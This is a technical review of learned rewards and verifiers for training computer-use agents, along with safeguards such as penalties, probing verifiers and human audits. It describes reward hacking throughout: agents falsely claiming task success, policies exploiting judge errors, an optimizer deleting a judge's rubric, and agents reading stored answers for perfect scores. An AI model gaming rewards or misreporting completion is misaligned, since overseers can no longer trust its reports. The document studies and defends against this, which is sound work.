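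If a reward model also helps train a second agent built on a different base model, it probably isn't just fitted to the first agent's quirks. However, both systems changed much more than the reward, so neither figure isolates the reward's effect. The figures are also independent evidence only to the extent that WebArena-Lite's checkers produced them, and they don't measure how many failures the reward model accepts.

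Wang and colleagues chose explicit milestones partly because learned process rewards are prone to over-optimization. They describe milestones as hard objectives with verifiable reliability. But one model determines whether the agent has reached each milestone and another determines whether it has reached the goal, so a policy could still get reward by exploiting these models' mistakes.

### Which mistakes does a policy find first?

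A reward model may have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. Their experiments used text answers to math problems, not trajectories. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy answered the problems, and its only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. A program that the policy could not access checked whether the answers were actually correct.

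The researchers studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as meaningless symbols or a bare assertion that the answer is correct. For each kind, they measured two quantities before training: how often the policy produced it, and how often the judge accepted it. Each update used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded worthless answers per update is

exposure = 256 × (share of answers of this kind) × (share of them that the judge accepts)

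A kind of answer that makes up 4% of all answers and misleads the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A kind that makes up 0.3% has an exposure of only 0.7, even though it misleads the judge 90% of the time.

The policy almost never produced such answers on its own. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds, and the three runs that started without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 updates. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed examples into an earlier round of fine-tuning, varying the amount of each kind between runs. This let them vary how often the policy produced a worthless answer without changing the judge.

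Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure:

| Prediction from | Correct in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| How often the judge accepts it | 6 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 |

Predictions based on exposure were also correct in six more runs, whose fine-tuning data contained only two kinds that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose these pairs so that the exposure-based prediction would differ from one of the simpler predictions.

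A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. The six judges measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99% on the policy's own answers. One verifier was more accurate than the model it was built from, but on hard problems policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one. Training had made the verifier better at judging normal answers but worse at judging some worthless ones.

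When Lyu and colleagues used a program to reject the first kind of answer that a policy had exploited, the policy switched to another kind. In the two runs where they tried this, exploitation started only 10 and 20 updates later. In several other runs, the policy later switched from the first kind to a second that the judge accepted more often.

#### Hard tasks make exploitation pay

All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight tries. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones.

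The likely reason is the way in which the training method compares answers. It uses the same group-based advantage as Shum and colleagues' training, with eight answers to each problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

Suppose a web agent makes eight attempts at a difficult purchase under the same method, and all of them fail. A checker would give every attempt 0, and the policy would learn nothing. If a learned reward accepts one false claim of success, q is 1/8 and that attempt has an advantage of 2.5. On an easy purchase with six real successes and one accepted false claim, the attempt with the false claim has an advantage of only 0.35.

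The agent from the first table shows the same pattern. Its average reward is 0.48, but a failure with a false claim earns 0.6 on average, so training makes such failures more common. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, its average reward would be 0.83. Training would then make both kinds of failure rarer, although those with a false claim would decline more slowly.

A developer might most want a learned reward for difficult tasks without a checker, where the agent has few real successes to learn from. These results suggest that the agent is also most likely to exploit the reward on such tasks.

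#### From math answers to trajectories

Lyu and colleagues trained one small policy on short answers, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They also had to add the worthless answers to the training data. Their results are good evidence about how a policy comes to exploit one flaw before another, but they don't show how often agents do this.

Agents may start making false claims without such help. Suppose that each update uses 256 attempts, half of them fail, 30% of the failures end with a false claim of completion, and the reward model accepts 40% of those claims. The exposure is then about 15. In the main math runs, no kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, though that threshold may not apply to agents. Before training, a developer can label a sample of the policy's failures to measure how often they end with a false claim and how often the reward model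 accepts one.

Fine-tuning can also add false successes by accident. *Weblica* (2026), another training environment for web agents, used a prompted GPT-4o judge to filter a stronger agent's attempts, which left 51,700 trajectories for supervised training. A GPT-4o judge then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The judge agreed with people on 88% of verdicts. If some of the disagreements were false successes, supervised training taught the policy the kind of behavior that reinforcement learning then rewarded. In the math experiments, a few percent of such examples were enough to start exploitation. Nothing suggests that this happened with Weblica, but using the same judge for both stages makes it more likely.

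An optimizer can also exploit flaws in the software around a reward model. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to score higher, mostly for reviewing contracts. These systems search over prompts without retraining a model. The report has a single author and no controlled comparison. In one case, an optimizer deleted a code-quality judge's entire rubric. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. These defaults happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real ratings were, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

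In another case, agents got a perfect score by reading answers stored in their environment, although their true success rate was 68%. A better judge would not have prevented either failure. A trajectory reward depends on similar software to collect screenshots, shorten long records and read the judge's verdict. If a missing screenshot or an unreadable verdict gets a higher reward than an ordinary failed attempt, a policy can learn to cause these errors.

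## Which safeguards keep the reward useful during training?

Developers can slow the policy's movement toward failed attempts with high scores, give the judge better evidence, or check by hand how often the reward is wrong.

### Short moves and fresh attempts

The usual restraint is a penalty on the distance from a reference policy. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal new policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

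π_ref(h|x) × exp(R(x, h) ÷ β)

Suppose the reward model scores buying the right sneakers at 0.8 and a wrong purchase with a confident claim of success at 0.9. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of false successes to correct purchases by exp(0.1 ÷ 0.05) = 7.4. If the reference policy produces one false success for every eight correct purchases, the new policy produces almost as many false successes as correct purchases.

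If the penalty always measures distance from the original policy, the ratio stays the same however long training continues, but the penalty also limits how much the agent can improve. Choudhury instead measures distance from the previous round's policy, which lets the agent keep improving but allows another factor of 7.4 each round. A second round with the same reward model would produce almost seven false successes for every correct purchase. The penalty therefore only gives the developer time to retrain the reward model on the new policy's attempts, which Choudhury does after each round.

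Retraining helps only if the labels for the new attempts are right. AgentPRM gets them from the environment. InversePRM needs no new labels because it counts all of the agent's attempts as negative, but these labels become less accurate as the agent improves. Without a checker or demonstrations, the developer has to pay people to label the attempts or use a prompted judge. A judge that accepted a false claim in the first round will probably accept it again, and retraining on its verdicts reinforces the mistake.

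Choudhury also tested a way to train with fewer fresh attempts. He mixed the process reward in equal parts with an estimate of how much each action improves on the expected result of an older policy, which had a success rate of 65%. With 10,000 fresh attempts, success fell to 32% in the unstable run with the ordinary reward, but rose steadily to 82% with the mixed reward. The estimate came from about 70,000 attempts by the older policy, so this method only helps developers who already have many old attempts with known outcomes.

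The penalty can also cause numerical trouble. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained desktop and phone agents with a prompted judge as the reward. Let ρ be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. A common formula for the penalty is ρ − log ρ − 1. When the token has become a thousand times less probable, this equals about 992 and can destabilize the update. They used ½(log ρ)² instead, which equals about 24 in the same case, and report more stable training. They advise against dropping the penalty, because the policy may then drift.

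### Judges that fail together

Combining several judges catches far fewer false successes when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges each accept 20% of failures and their mistakes are independent, all three accept the same failure only 0.8% of the time. But if there are 15% of failures that all three judges accept, perhaps because the last screenshot shows a confirmation page for the wrong sneakers, requiring a unanimous vote lowers the acceptance rate only from 20% to about 15%. Training then makes these failures more common, because they are almost the only ones that still receive a reward.

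Sun and colleagues found that prompted judges share many mistakes when they tested voting. Shared mistakes probably also explain why Choudhury's ensemble gave no warning of over-optimization. Its reward models all learned from attempts by the same earlier policy. Those attempts did not include the behavior that the new policy developed, so the models could all overrate it.

ZeroGUI asks one model several times whether an attempt succeeded and accepts the attempt only if most of the answers are yes, or all of them in a stricter version. The model sees every screenshot but none of the agent's own writing, so the agent can't earn a reward just by adding a false claim at the end. Yang and colleagues focused on preventing false successes because these did more harm in their experiments than rejected successes. They suggest that a positive reward gives the policy more information about what to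 do than a negative one.

Training with these rewards raised the success rates of two agents on OSWorld by 14% and 63% in relative terms. This shows that the rewards were useful, but not that the vote was responsible. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) compared ZeroGUI's majority vote with DigiRL's method, a single verdict based on the final screenshot, using the same 4-billion-parameter model for both. The vote agreed with the checkers more often on desktop tasks (71.5% against 63.7%) and phone tasks (73.0% against 68.3%), but less often on web tasks (51.0% against 57.8%). The vote also uses more screenshots, which may explain its gains on desktop and phone tasks.

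### Inspecting the environment after the attempt

A judge that sees only the record can't verify that a file was saved if no screenshot shows it. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent to look for the missing evidence. GPT-4o writes a probing task, which the second agent carries out on the phone. If the original task was to take two photos, the probing task might be to find the newest photos in the gallery. The second agent then summarizes both the original attempt and what it found, and GPT-4o checks whether the two summaries agree.

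Probing is easier than doing the task. On three sets of phone tasks, the same agent completed 64% to 67% of the probing tasks but only 28% to 54% of the original ones, and probing took about half as many steps. But about a third of the probes failed, and a failed probe can make a successful attempt look like a failure. ProRe still judged 93.7% of more than 3,000 attempts correctly.

Cui and colleagues thought that ProRe probes too much and makes too little use of the trajectory. Their verifier, VAGEN, starts with the cheapest evidence:

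1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the final screenshot.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it retrieves earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it operates the computer, using the interface, shell commands or Python code.

Cui and colleagues compared several verifiers on attempts at desktop tasks by a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. All the verifiers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded. "S" is success recall, and "F" is failure recall, estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. All values are percentages.

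| Verifier | Claude's attempts: accuracy | S | F | UI-TARS's attempts: accuracy | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL's method | 73.8 | 72.8 | 76 | 79.8 | 52.9 | 90 |
| ZeroGUI's method | 83.7 | 88.2 | 75 | 86.7 | 79.4 | 90 |
| ProRe | 87.3 | 90.8 | 81 | 88.4 | 81.7 | 91 |
| VAGEN | 92.9 | 95.2 | 89 | 93.4 | 90.1 | 95 |

ZeroGUI's method accepts about as many failures as DigiRL's, although it is meant to reduce false successes. It does better because it recognizes more true successes. Only the two verifiers that inspect the environment reject more failures, and VAGEN does so by a clear margin on the strong agent's attempts.

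The human raters also disagreed with the benchmark's scripts. On Claude's attempts, VAGEN's precision is 94.0% by human judgment but 79.2% by the scripts, so the raters considered most of the apparent false successes to be real successes. This supports the suspicion that, on desktop tasks as well as on the web, strict checkers make judges look more lenient than they are.

VAGEN also gave the best results as a reward for reinforcement learning. With VAGEN as the reward, training on 6,000 synthetic tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%. With ProRe, it reached 30.5%, about 14 fewer tasks out of 361. The benchmark's scripts measured these results, so the gains can't come from an agent that merely learned to get high rewards from VAGEN.

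VAGEN's main drawback is the time it adds. Verifying one of Claude's attempts took about 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the attempt itself, so verification increased the number of steps by about 60%. VAGEN also needs a strong model. When Wang and colleagues ran it on a 4-billion-parameter model, it agreed with OSWorld's checkers on only 65.3% of attempts.

### Learning what to check

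ProRe and VAGEN use prompted models and need no checker labels for training. VeriCUA needs them because it trains a small model to decide what to inspect and when to stop.

The trainable model, called the Judge, reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots and writes three to five criteria for success. It marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is failure if any criterion is violated, and success only if all are satisfied. If the verdict is still open, a separate agent called the Probe, which is not trained, inspects the unresolved criteria for at most two rounds of 15 steps.

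A good criterion specifies where the Probe should look. One task was to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program. The trained Judge's criterion gave the setting's location, under Tools and Options, and the Probe checked it in two steps. When the criterion named only the setting, the Probe searched for nine steps and never found it.

Training began with about 1,270 verification runs in which the verdicts of a larger model, Kimi K2.6, matched the checkers. Reinforcement learning followed. An agent can attempt a task eight times from the same starting point, but the state in which each attempt leaves the computer may be impossible to reproduce, because replaying the actions may lead to a different one. The first probe may also change what a second would find. Wang and colleagues therefore ran one verification per finished attempt and compared its reward with the average over different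 attempts in the same batch.

| Judge's verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These rewards determine when probing is worthwhile. Let c be the chance that the Judge is right without probing and d the chance that it is right afterwards. Ignoring unresolved verdicts, the expected reward is 1.7c − 0.7 without probing and d − 0.3 with it, so probing pays only if

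d > 1.7c − 0.4

A Judge that is 75% sure should probe only if probing would raise its accuracy to at least 87.5%. If it is more than 82% sure, it should never probe, even if the probe would always reveal the truth. This rule limits the resources used for verification, but the Judge will make a fair number of mistakes that a probe could have prevented.

Wang and colleagues trained the Judge only on OSWorld and measured its agreement with the checkers on three benchmarks: OSWorld, MobileWorld's phone tasks, and WebArena-Verified.

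| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

Training clearly helped the Judge on OSWorld, where the test covers 414 attempts. The evidence for transfer to the other two benchmarks is weak, because each has only 100 attempts and the trained Judge leads its untrained version by about four attempts on one and one on the other. On OSWorld, the trained Judge is barely ahead of GPT-5.4, though it is far smaller and used less than half as many Probe tokens as GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. The test leaves out attempts whose outcome changed when the researchers replayed them, which probably makes it easier than real use.

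#### VeriCUA as a reward

The researchers then used different verifiers to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 single-application tasks, and held out 74 multi-application tasks. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts, calculated from the published percentages.

| Reward | Training tasks (206) | Held-out tasks (74) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 110 | 13 |
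| ZeroGUI's vote | 112 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, untrained Judge | 113 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, trained Judge | 115 | 17 |

With the trained Judge, the agent improved by 3.21 points overall (nine more tasks) and 5.40 points on the held-out tasks (four more). It solved only four more tasks than with the untrained Judge. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't show what would happen on tasks without a checker. The Judge's training set had 280 tasks, as many as the agent's training and held-out tasks combined, so the Judge had apparently learned from the checkers' verdicts on the same tasks for which it later supplied the reward. A developer who has those checkers could use them to train the agent directly.

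Inspection contributed little to this reward, because the Judge attempted a probe in only 4.28% of its decisions during the agent's training and based almost all its verdicts on the ordinary record. On the OSWorld test set, by contrast, forbidding probes lowered agreement from 82.0% to 74.1%.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many failures the Judge accepted during this training, but their other figures give a lower limit. The Judge disagreed with the checkers on 18.6% of verdicts. Its false-negative rate (successes it rejected) was 4.6%, and another 0.4% of outputs were unresolved, so in at least 13.6% of all verdicts it accepted an attempt that the checker rejected. Some of these may be the checkers' mistakes. Still, the improvement they report is in the false-negative rate, which fell from 10.0% with the untrained Judge, and not in the false successes that a policy can exploit.

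### When probing is unsafe or impossible

A verifier that changes the environment can destroy evidence or do harm. VeriCUA's instructions for web tasks forbid the Probe from creating, editing, deleting, sending, submitting or purchasing anything, but a model that can click on a page can still break them. Even looking can change the environment. For example, if the task was to leave a message unread, opening it to check makes the attempt fail.

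Repeating an inspection is even harder. ProRe can run several probes in parallel by replaying the agent's actions on copies of the phone, but if the agent bought sneakers from a real shop, each replay would order another pair. Cui and colleagues note that restoring a saved machine is slow and that replays don't always produce the same result. They instead restrict VAGEN to reading, run it several times on the same machine, and take a majority vote. Repetition improved VAGEN's accuracy more than that of the other methods they tested. They suggest that VAGEN's many tools give it more ways to check an attempt, so repeated runs may find different evidence, whereas repeated votes on the same screenshots add no new evidence.

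Some evidence is unavailable to the verifier. Phones usually offer no command line, a replay may lose unsaved edits, and old records can't be probed at all. Inspection also gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, if the verifier checks only a file's name, the policy might learn to save a file with the right name and the wrong contents.

### Rewarding steps

Another safeguard is to reward each step rather than the whole attempt, so that a false claim at the end earns at most one step's reward. Step rewards aren't enough by themselves, since AgentPRM also scores steps and its policy still over-optimized the scores. How well they work depends on who judges the steps and how the training compares them.

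*GUI-Shepherd* (2025) trained a step reward model on 52,000 interactions that people had scored, with explanations by GPT-4o. Using it as the reward raised an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld by 7.7 points, or about nine tasks if the test used the full set of 116. This was clearly more than the gain from outcome reward models. On AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, the agent's rate of choosing the same type of action as the recording rose by 2.2 points, which is weak evidence that it completes more tasks. Human scoring is the main expense, and the scores may become less useful once the agent reaches situations that the data doesn't cover.

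*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects new situations in each of ten rounds by having the current policy attempt 256 web tasks. The policy then proposes several next actions for each situation it reached, and a prompted model judges whether each action would advance the task. For clicks, the judge sees the proposed location marked on the screenshot. The proposed actions are not executed, which saves time but means that the judge must predict their effects.

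The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent. Both baselines learn only from the agent's successful attempts.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Reward for matching the recorded action | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

In a separate test on WebVoyager, He and colleagues restricted the judged reward to successful attempts too. The agent's success rate was then 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge, only about 2 points higher than that of the agent rewarded for matching recorded actions. Most of PRO-CUA's lead on this benchmark therefore seems to come from learning from failed attempts. However, GPT-5 decided whether the agents had succeeded, so mistakes that it shares with the step judges could inflate the gains.

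Of the two judges in that test, GPT-5-mini accepted about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70%, yet the agents trained with them were almost equally good. This makes sense because the update compares only actions proposed in the same situation, so a judge has no effect where it accepts all of them. The agent also can't collect more reward by adding steps. A judge that favors a particular kind of wrong action would still steer the policy toward such actions.

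*OS-Themis* (2026) still gives a verdict on the whole attempt but reaches it in stages. One model picks out the important steps as milestones, another judges each milestone, and a further module reviews the verdict. This helps catch evidence that a judge might miss in a long record, but small errors can add up. If success requires five milestones and the judge recognizes each completed one 97% of the time, it accepts only 86% of successful attempts, assuming independent errors. Such a system needs a way to correct these errors without becoming lenient again.

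Some methods use step rewards alongside the outcome verdict. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) starts with a verdict from the environment or a verifier, then uses step rewards to adjust how much credit each action gets. In a setup like this, training can still reward the wrong behavior if the verdict marks a failed attempt as a success.

### Auditing the reward by hand

All these safeguards can fail without the learned reward showing it, so a developer still needs an independent measure of success. The simplest is to draw a random sample of accepted attempts and have people check them. Suppose that 20 of 100 turn out to be false successes. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, is

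[0.20 + 1.92/100 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.96/100²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/100)

which runs from 13% to 29%. The reward's precision on the current attempts is therefore probably between 71% and 87%. With 80 false successes among 400 audited attempts, the range for the false share would narrow to 16% to 24%. At the rate for OSReward's labels, about 47 minutes of human work per trajectory, the smaller audit would take around 80 hours and the larger one more than 300. A single reviewer per attempt would be cheaper but less reliable.

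The audited sample has to come from the current policy. When the shopping agent learned to claim success after every failure, its average reward rose from 0.48 to 0.72 without any gain in true success. False successes rose from 25% to 50% of its accepted attempts. A developer who relied on the first audit would conclude that the agent had improved a lot. Multiplying each reward by the precision from a fresh audit gives 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36 and 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36, so the share of attempts that were both accepted and truly successful hadn't changed.

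Small audits detect only large changes. If the false share rose from 20% to 35% between two audits of 100, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is probably real. A rise from 20% to 30% would be only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

The audit should also include some rejected attempts, because accepted attempts can't reveal that the reward rejects a new and correct route, such as finding the sneakers through the category menu. Where possible, the reviewers should have access to the environment.

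When an audit finds a new kind of false success, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy and retrain the reward model with the falsely successful attempts labeled as failures. The next audit should follow soon after training resumes, because the policy may start exploiting another weakness in the reward model, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' math experiments.
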